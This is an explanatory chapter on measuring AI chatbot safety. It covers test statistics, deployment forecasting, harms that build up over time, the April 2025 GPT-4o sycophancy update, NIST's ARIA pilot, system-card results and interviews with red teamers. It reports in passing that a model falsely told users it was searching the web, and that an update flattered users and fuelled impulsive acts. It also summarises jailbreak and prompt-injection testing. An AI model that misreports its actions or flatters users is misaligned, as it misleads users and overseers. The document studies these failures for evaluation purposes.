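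Comparing more systems increases the chance of a false alarm. Five chatbots make ten pairs, and if the ten comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if all five were equally safe. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to several models, so that an analyst can first test whether they differ at all.

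None of these methods corrects for a judge's bias. If the judge that produced the 8.4% rate graded 100,000 independent responses, the confidence interval would be about 8.2% to 8.6%, which is narrow but far from the true rate of 4%.

### Why a test rate is not the rate in use

Test prompts are usually much more provocative than what most users write. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that it built its safety tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

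*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has tried to estimate a new model's harm rate in use by replaying past conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next response, and a language model checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with their forecasts.

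The method was better than OpenAI's difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts seven times. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

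Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while telling the user it was searching. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

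The judge's errors matter more at such low rates. If a harm occurs in ten of every 100,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about 100 of its roughly 110 flags would be false. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect. Because they used the same graders before and after release, a forecast can match the later rate even if both are wrong.

Replaying conversations also requires data that outsiders don't have. When OpenAI instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That may still be accurate enough for an outside auditor to notice a large change. The travel company could replay its own customers' conversations if the customers had agreed to it. But customers may start asking different questions when the chatbot gains a new feature, and the method covers only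 the chatbot's next response, not how the customer would have reacted to it.

Even a very large sample can miss a rare failure. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, yet a service that sends ten million responses a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure about ten times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, which may be tiny, instead of recording whether the prompt failed. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow as they add prompts, and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

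In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of ten prompts typically fails once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 100 fails once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 1,000 prompts would fail about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 15. A test of 100 prompts would probably show no failures, but the developer could use the trend to anticipate trouble at a larger scale.

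When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. At that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which could give developers false confidence. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful response. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same source. The travel company therefore could not use it to forecast what customers will see from 200 prompts that its staff invented. Attackers who change their approach in response to the chatbot would also break the assumption.

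## Harms that do not show in a single response

Suppose a 78-year-old woman asks a travel company's chatbot for a walking holiday, and it recommends a coach tour. The reply is polite, and a good judge would pass it. But if the chatbot recommends coach tours to most customers over 75 and mountain routes to 40-year-olds who make the same request, it is treating older people as frail, and nobody could tell that from one reply.

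Whether a reply does harm can depend on who reads it. A chatbot's assurance that a resort's altitude bothers nobody is harmless until someone with a heart condition relies on it. Other harms build up slowly, as when a chatbot agrees with everything a lonely man writes until he stops asking anyone else for advice. A travel company could use a test set to find out whether its chatbot suggests coach tours because of a customer's age, by sending the same request with different ages and comparing the replies. But no set of prompts can show what the heart patient decides to do, or how the lonely man is doing three months later.

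In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call a system's immediate output a first-order effect and the longer-term results of people using it second-order effects. They point out that most benchmarks for generative AI score each question and answer separately. Such a test can measure how often the answers are accurate, but not how people interpret them or what they do next.

### Three layers, from output to society

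Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose testing for each risk at three layers. The capability layer covers a system's outputs, including how often they are harmful, and its parts, such as training data. The human interaction layer covers effects on the people who use the system, and whether it works better for some than for others. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. The approach draws on the principle from safety engineering that a complex system can cause an accident even though every part passed its own test, because the parts and the people interact in ways nobody examined.

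At the capability layer, researchers measure misinformation by how often a system states something false, for example by checking its answers against Wikipedia. That rate is a poor guide to how many people the system will mislead. Few people would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, but many might believe a plausible error about a medicine. How credible a claim seems also depends on what readers already believe and how much they trust the source, and checking the output can't reveal either.

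At the human interaction layer, researchers show people the output and find out whether they believe it or change their views. These experiments can also uncover side effects of a remedy. When a platform labels some stories as false, readers may become more likely to believe the unlabeled ones. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to check whether labels on AI-generated content have the same effect.

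At the systemic layer, researchers study whether public trust in the news falls, or how much false synthetic material is in circulation. They can try to forecast such effects before a system is released, but can measure them only after many people have used it for some time. They also need a point of comparison. One study, for example, compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, across places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

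Measuring what happens after a response can change which of two systems seems worse. Suppose 10,000 customers ask each of two travel chatbots whether they need a visa. The first is wrong 2% of the time, and 30% of the people it misinforms don't check, so 60 travel without the right papers. The second is wrong 4% of the time but always links to the embassy's website, and only 5% of the people it misinforms don't check, so 20 travel without the right papers. Testing only the responses would favour the first chatbot. If travel blogs copied the errors, even people who checked might find the wrong answer confirmed, which a study of individual customers would not predict.

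Few evaluations have gone past the first layer. Weidinger and colleagues report in their later paper on evaluation science that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is hard to spot in a single response, because "trust your instincts" may be good or terrible advice depending on the person's instincts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

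OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching the update. The results of automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. These users seemed to like it.

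Experienced OpenAI staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it, but no launch test measured it. The company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the launch process.

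The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the doubts of a few testers. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test also judged the update by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

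By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Its account gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let testers' judgements block a launch even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* later claimed that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model that August, was less sycophantic.

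Willison (2025), discussing OpenAI's account on his blog, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is a fair reading of this launch. The case shows that every metric can look good when none of them measures the fault, and that testers can notice a problem they weren't told to check for. But it doesn't show that testers' instincts are generally reliable, since we know about these misgivings only because the update failed in public. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not say in its account how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out to be fine.

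Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so only 23% of their warnings would be right. A company that blocked every flagged update would usually be blocking a sound one. But a warning would raise the probability of a fault from 10% to 23%, which would justify a few days' investigation. To find out the real figures, a company could record its testers' verdicts before each launch and compare them with what happened afterwards. It would also need to ask testers what exactly had bothered them, because a comment like "slightly off", which OpenAI received, is a reason to look more closely but doesn't identify what to fix.

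### Conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an attempt to measure such harms. It covered conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, were at risk of suicide or self-harm, or had become emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

For each subject, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the warning signs and to good and bad responses. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, has to distinguish healthy use from an attachment that crowds out someone's relationships or obligations. OpenAI drafts these definitions, then has outside experts review them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed by writing ideal responses, analysing or rating the models' responses, or advising on the approach.

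Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, and more of it if they gave most responses the same rating. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they judged half the responses undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they judged a fifth undesirable.

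The table compares OpenAI's results on its difficult test conversations with its estimates for real use. The fifth row follows from the two above it.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Automated test: August GPT-5 responses that followed the guide | 27% | 77% | 50% |
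| Automated test: updated GPT-5 responses that followed the guide | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in failures on the automated test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rates on the test are not those of real use. The updated model did better on all three subjects both on the test and in the estimates from real use, but by different amounts. The clinicians' ratings show smaller improvements, but they are not directly comparable because they compare the updated model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5.

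OpenAI also doesn't give the failure rate that remains in real use. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The difference matters because so many people could be affected. If 0.15% of 500 million weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be 750,000 people a week. The prevalence figures are also uncertain, because these conversations are so rare that even with a small false positive rate, false positives can outnumber real cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

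These measurements go further than testing one isolated reply, but most still assess what the chatbot writes. A response that suggests a helpline may score well whether or not the person calls. A response that gently encourages someone to see friends follows the guide on emotional reliance, but only contact with that person over several months would show whether they became less reliant. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a newspaper article, describes the upgrade as offering an "illusion of care" and points to the hundreds of millions of people who use the chatbot. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards work from the article's criticism or from OpenAI's summary figures alone.

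OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) covers risks that no single message reveals. Someone might describe a wish to hurt another person in one conversation and ask a seemingly ordinary question in the next. To connect the two, a model writes short notes about serious safety concerns, which the chatbot can consult for a limited time. In internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, responses across several conversations improved by 52% for risks to other people and by 39% for risks of suicide or self-harm. Within long single conversations, they improved by 16% for risks to others and by 50% for suicide or self-harm.

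OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. If 40% of responses were safe at first, a 50% improvement could mean a rise to 60% or to 90%. In October, the company had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A score of 95% cannot improve by half, so the later tests must have been harder or the starting model worse. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. This is a concern because an error in a note could affect how the chatbot treats someone in a later conversation.

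### What each method can observe

Several methods can detect harms that tests of single responses miss. No method detects all of them, and the methods closest to real life are usually the hardest to repeat.

| Method | What it observes | Main cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated long conversations | How a system's responses change over many turns | Computing | High if the simulated user and settings stay the same |
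| Controlled user studies | How using a system affects people, compared with another group | Participants and researchers' time | Others can repeat the method, but with different people |
| Field testing | What people do with a system in realistic tasks | Participants and annotators | Lower, because people choose their own words and goals |
| Monitoring of real use | What happens at full scale, including rare cases | Access to data and protection of privacy | Continuous, but users and products change |
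| Incident reports | Harms that someone noticed and reported | Investigation and follow-up | Low, because reporting varies |

Simulated conversations can show whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic by the fiftieth message. But a simulated user cannot become lonelier or lose money, so even a long simulated conversation tests only the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues thought in 2023 that methods for simulating human participants were too new to support decisions about AI.

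A controlled study can show that a system caused a change. Researchers might randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot or a more candid one, then measure their confidence in a bad decision. But the situation resembles ordinary use less as researchers control it more tightly, and participants tend to come from educated groups in rich countries. Small studies also miss rare harms. If 0.15% of users become emotionally reliant on one version of a chatbot and 0.225% on another, reliance is 50% more common with the second version. A study would need about 52,000 people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers need fewer people if they measure something that applies to every participant, such as a score on a loneliness questionnaire, or if they recruit people who are especially at risk.

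Monitoring can cover enough people to find rare cases, but it seldom shows what caused them. If the heaviest users of a chatbot are also the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use it more. A company can follow up with interviews or surveys, or test a change on a randomly chosen group of users. It also has to decide how closely it may monitor people at vulnerable moments. Outsiders usually depend on what the company chooses to publish.

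Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody knew to look for. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a US database of adverse reactions to vaccines. Its reports helped uncover heart inflammation in some people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, which led to a warning and changed dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Reports alone cannot give a harm rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. A sudden increase in reports may mean that a product has become more dangerous, or only that a news story prompted more people to report.

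### NIST's pilot of three kinds of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing together in a pilot of its ARIA programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning travel.

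The tasks stood in for more serious risks. For example, revealing a plot twist represented releasing private or dangerous information, and inventing a landmark represented making confident false statements in general. In the field tests, people used the applications for their own purposes and then answered questions about the experience, including how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. The answers record people's intentions at the end of a session but not what they did later.

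NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. The columns describe different tasks, so their scores are not comparable.

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

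Each application got its worst score from a different method. Someone who ran only the fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner nearly free of risk, but it scored above 2 in both red teaming and field testing. The meal planner's score was about twice as high with the fixed prompts as with either of the other methods. There were only three fixed prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. Few people planning dinner would write one of the meal prompts, which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

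The overall scores also need careful reading, because a bad score does not necessarily mean that a system leaked secrets. The television guide scored 4.29 in the field tests, where higher is worse, partly because users' responses gave it 5.00, compared with 3.58 from the annotators. But the users' score for whether it had revealed spoilers was 0, the best possible. They were unhappy because they found the guide's answers unhelpful and incomplete.

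In NIST's count of broken rules, annotators found a violation in 49 of 267 calibrated judgements (18%), but they counted both releasing forbidden content and withholding permitted content. The data also came from all three kinds of testing, so 18% is not the rate that ordinary users would experience.

The pilot shows that an evaluator can collect all three kinds of evidence on the same applications. It included 508 annotated conversations and was far smaller than the field tests NIST envisaged in 2024, which might involve several thousand people over repeated sessions. Those larger tests would be better suited to measuring harms that build up over time. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

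### Is a weak proxy better than no number?

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something that is not. The travel company can't easily measure whether its chatbot makes customers overconfident, but it could count how often the chatbot praises a customer's plan. If praise rose from 20% of replies to 60% after an update, the company would have good reason to investigate, even if it didn't know how much harm resulted and some of the praise might be deserved.

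If the company tries to reduce this count, engineers could ban phrases such as "great choice", and the count would fall while the chatbot went on approving bad plans in less enthusiastic language. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. A better proxy would be harder to satisfy without solving the problem. The company could give the chatbot plans that contain a serious flaw, such as a 20-minute connection between two airports, and count how often it points the flaw out.

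A proxy can also influence what other people choose to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe two test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, that were built to study how language programs work out whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers now commonly use them to measure "bias" in large generative systems by testing how the systems link gender and occupation. Researchers testing image generators have adopted the same narrow idea of bias. In Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 survey, 14 of the 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping looked at gender and occupation, while age, disability, religion and social class received little attention. Nobody had shown that harms in those areas mattered less, but reusing an existing measure is easier than building a new one.

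OpenAI's experience in April 2025 offers evidence both for and against relying on measurements. Users' approval in the A/B test was a weak proxy for whether the update was good for them, yet OpenAI gave it more weight than the testers' misgivings. Without the test, the company might have held the update back. But it also had no measure of sycophancy, and even a crude one might have strengthened the testers' case. OpenAI has since said it will block launches on the basis of proxy measurements when a problem is hard to quantify.

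A weak proxy is therefore usually better than no number for raising an alarm, but it can be worse than none when a company uses it to dismiss other evidence. Checking a proxy against what it stands for makes it more trustworthy. For example, energy use is a rough proxy for a system's environmental impact, but a study of a particular data centre may find that the greater strain is on the local water supply. Similarly, the travel company could ask some of the customers whose plans its chatbot had praised how their holidays went.

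## How developers combine manual and automated testing

Developers who use both manual and automated testing have to decide which to start with, and what people should still do once a machine scores the responses. Microsoft publishes advice on both questions for customers who build products on OpenAI's models. AI companies also describe their own tests in the model cards or system cards they release with new models.

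### The order Microsoft recommends

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends using both manual and automated testing. Staff write varied prompts that are likely to produce each harm on their list, send them to the system, save the responses and score them against a written definition. They do all of this manually before planning how to automate it.

Scoring responses by hand first exposes problems with the definition while they are still easy to fix. If two staff members score 30 responses and disagree about eight, they can discuss those eight in an hour and rewrite the rule. If they had automated first, the judge would have applied one reading of the rule to thousands of responses, and the harm rate would not have shown that another reading was possible.

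Microsoft lists three uses for manual measurement. While engineers work on a particular harm, they can keep checking a small set of cases by hand until the harm stops appearing. Staff can use manual scores to define and report results until the automated ones are reliable enough to use alone. After that, people should spot-check the automated scores from time to time. Automated measurement is meant to cover many more cases and catch regressions as the system, its safeguards and the way people use it change. On its training page, Microsoft also says that people should keep testing by hand to cover new scenarios.

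Microsoft does not say what level of reliability is enough, so each company has to choose the error rates it will accept. A clean result on 30 prompts is weak evidence that a problem is solved, because a system that fails nearly 10% of the time could still pass them all, and engineers who have spent a week fixing those same prompts should expect it to pass. The result is a good reason to move on to a larger test, as Microsoft suggests.

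The company adds a fourth stage, operate, to its sequence of identify, measure and mitigate. It says the four stages correspond closely to the functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI. The operate stage includes releasing a product to a few people first, preparing to withdraw it quickly, and giving users buttons to mark a response as inaccurate or harmful. Users' reports can reveal failures that the testers missed.

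### One failure, from discovery to regression test

Suppose a tester at the travel company poses as a 76-year-old customer and asks the chatbot how to download a boarding pass. It replies, "Why not get one of the grandchildren to do it?" The tester saves the conversation and the chatbot's settings, then sends the same request 20 more times. Nine of the new replies also suggest handing the job to a younger relative, so the problem recurs.

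The staff next write variants, in 20 families of ten prompts each. Each family covers one topic, such as boarding passes, hiring a car or reading a map, and varies the customer's age and tone. A language model can produce many of the rewordings from a few human examples, though someone has to delete the ones that make no sense. The staff also write comparison prompts, some with a 40-year-old customer to show whether age makes a difference. In others, an older customer says that a granddaughter handles the bookings, so a chatbot that has learned never to mention relatives would give a worse answer.

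Two people score 50 of the replies by hand and disagree about whether "your grandson may find the app easier" is demeaning. They agree to count a reply as demeaning if it assumes from age alone that the customer cannot do something, but not if the customer has asked for help or mentioned a difficulty. They add this rule to the company's definition, with examples of replies that count as demeaning and replies that do not.

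They then show ten of the families to the engineers and give the other ten to a separate tester, much as Google keeps its assurance evaluations away from developers. They split the set by family because prompts within a family are very similar. If the engineers saw half of the boarding-pass prompts, a fix for those would probably work on the hidden half too, and the company would mistake it for a general improvement.

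Before relying on the automated judge to apply the new rule, staff test it on replies that nobody used in writing the rule and compare its verdicts with two people's labels. If the judge passes too many patronising replies, staff can improve its instructions or keep scoring this harm by hand.

The company adds the prompts to the test it runs on every version of the chatbot. At first, 40% of the replies in each half are demeaning. The engineers' fix reduces this to 4% in the visible half but only to 18% in the hidden half, so it works mainly on the tasks they knew about. A more general instruction lowers the rate in the hidden half to 5%. Six months later, the company switches to a newer language model and the rate rises to 30%. The staff notice immediately because the test still includes the boarding pass prompts, which nobody would have thought to try again by hand.

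### Why people should read the passes as well as the flags

By this time the company's full test has 2,000 cases, and the judge flags 100 of the responses. The staff read all 100 and agree with 80 of the flags. If they stop there, they will report a harm rate of 4%, down from 5% because they removed 20 false alarms. Reviewing only the flagged responses can't raise the rate, because it doesn't find any harmful responses among the 1,900 that the judge passed.

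Suppose they also read a random sample of 190 passes and find four demeaning replies. That suggests about 40 among all 1,900:

estimated demeaning replies = 80 + (4 ÷ 190) × 1,900 = 120

The harm rate is then 6%, and the judge caught only about two thirds of the demeaning replies. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only four misses. The true number of misses could plausibly be from about 11 to 100, which would put the harm rate between about 4.6% and 9%.

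If a new version of the chatbot began its patronising replies with an apology, the judge might miss more of them. The number of flags would fall, and reviewers who read only flagged replies would not see the ones the judge missed.

If few of the replies that the judge passes are harmful, a small sample will often contain none of them. When 0.5% are harmful, someone who reads 100 at random has a 61% chance of finding none. The staff can improve their chances by reading more of the replies that the judge scored just below the threshold, and any that resemble customers' complaints. They still need to read some passed replies at random, because the judge can also score a harmful reply far below the threshold.

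### How Google reviewed the flags for Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports its automated safety test results only as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3 Flash. The change was −3.9% for text prompts, −2.6% for prompts in several languages and 0% for prompts with images. The minus signs alone do not show whether safety improved, because Google marks improvements and regressions by colour, but Google says the new model did better overall on both safety and tone. Without the underlying rates, readers cannot tell whether a difference of 3.9 percentage points is, for example, between 1% and 4.9% or between 40% and 43.9%.

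Google expects the results of these tests to vary, so its staff checked the flagged content for egregious or dangerous material. They concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This makes a serious new problem among the flagged responses less likely. But the review Google describes covered only flagged content, so it could not have found harmful responses that the tests missed. A response can also break a safety policy without being egregious. Google does not say how many responses the staff read, or how many of the losses were false positives rather than real but not egregious.

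Google had also refined its automated tests to reduce both kinds of error and updated the prompts, so it warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. This means readers cannot add the changes in this card to those in the previous one to work out how safety has changed over two generations. Google would have to run the older models on the new tests to show that trend.

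Google had specialist red teams do other testing by hand. Like its assurance evaluators, these teams worked separately from the developers. They also looked for problems that Google's policies do not cover, and found no egregious ones. The model met the child safety thresholds that expert teams had set as a condition of launch. Google gives no counts for any of this, so readers cannot judge how thorough the red teams were.

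### What OpenAI did when its models passed nearly everything

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, so it can no longer show which model is safer. OpenAI had this problem with its standard tests for harmful content and introduced harder ones, which it calls Production Benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these use conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. The company also retired two prompt injection tests that recent models had saturated.

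Scores on the replacement tests are already close to the maximum. The model's resistance rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on attacks that hide instructions in outside material. Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which users try to override a developer's instructions, and OpenAI considers that test saturated too.

Developers can also remove the easy cases from a test set. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI says it filtered StrongReject, a test of jailbreaks, to remove examples that all its models had consistently handled safely, even the older GPT-4o. Filtering makes differences between models easier to see, but it also changes the scores. A model that fails ten of 1,000 prompts has a pass rate of 99%. If a developer removes 800 prompts that every model passes, the same ten failures give a pass rate of 95%.

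The shorter test can no longer reveal a regression on the prompts that the developer removed. A saturated test is useless for ranking models but can still detect when a model gets worse, and the travel company wants its boarding-pass prompts to become saturated. For Astra, OpenAI kept this kind of check by running regression tests on jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds.

Building a test from old failures also gives a new model an advantage. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, and each always fails on its own random 10% of prompts. If a developer builds a test from the first chatbot's failures, the first will fail every prompt and the second only about 10% of them. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks from automated attackers instructed to break OpenAI's earlier models, and the company says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore to be expected.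 Some of Astra's lead may come from this choice of prompts.

To make the jailbreak results more informative, OpenAI also took half of the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, and tested Astra with attackers that adapted to the model's answers. Astra did better than earlier models against those adaptive attackers as well. For Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used simulated deployment to forecast how much disallowed content would change in real use.

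People are still needed to find out why a score has changed. The faster version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on the filtered jailbreak test, and when OpenAI investigated, it found that the grader had made some of the errors. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original run. Companies have a reason to investigate a disappointing score, but a grader's mistakes can also make a score too good. OpenAI would have a better chance of finding those mistakes if it reviewed a few results whether or not they looked bad.

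Some findings from manual testing also become test cases. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests that came partly from human red teaming, and reports that Astra responded more safely. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the models that followed in November had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The company says it responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they would refuse. Thezvi thinks this solved only part of the problem.

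### Mixed results and expert judgement at Anthropic

A new model often improves on some harms and gets worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, compares the model's results on the company's standard tests with those of Claude Opus 5. The new model gave harmless answers to single prompts slightly less often, mainly on requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. Its results on child safety and mental health were about the same.

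Anthropic calls the overall performance "broadly comparable", but test results alone cannot support that verdict. A company must also decide how much a gain on biological weapons is worth against a loss on surveillance. The model showed a similar trade-off when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

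To assess the danger of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic also has people work with the model on long tasks. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic noted that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

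This exercise shows much more than a harm rate would, including how the model fails, but its results are harder to interpret. Participants were guessing what they could have done without the model, and only a comparison group working without it could test those guesses. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon. thezvi agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. Expert judgement can be as hard to check as a secret test set if the company does not say in advance what result would change its conclusion.

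### What red teamers say about the division of work

System cards describe the finished tests but include little about working life inside the companies. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One said that people were still needed to recognise some harmful content.

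Some automated part of the work. One red teamer needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a system but found little online. He had ChatGPT rewrite each good example in many ways, and his whole team adopted the method. Another thought that experts in each field would have to write the first examples before an automated tool could be useful. Both describe much the same division of labour as in the boarding-pass example, with people supplying the original cases and a machine generating variations.

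In other organisations, people manually did work that could be automated. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A team at a social media company divided a list of keywords among its four members and discussed only those words. A program could check most of such a list, leaving people free to look for harms that nobody had listed.

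Known problems can return after they are fixed. One manager told testers to use their imaginations, reasoning that engineers would already have dealt with any attack described online. That is a sensible use of testers' time only if an automated test reruns the known attacks to check that they no longer work.

Starting late can limit what testers are able to change. Ren and colleagues report that red teaming often began only after developers had built the system, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious finding could mean expensive rework. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. On a weather-forecasting product, managers ordered testers to stop after they found a flaw that the defenders could not repair. Adding a failure to the regression test makes it harder to forget, because it will reappear in the results for every version until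 someone fixes it, although managers can also delete the test case.

The red teams were usually smaller and more junior than the teams whose models they tested. In one project, six junior testers checked the work of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant saw a drawback in working closely with the developers, because testers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for faults where its developers expected them.

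These accounts cannot show how common such problems are. All the participants worked in China, five were university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers found many of them through other participants. Automated tools have also improved since the interviews, so fewer red teamers might reject them today.

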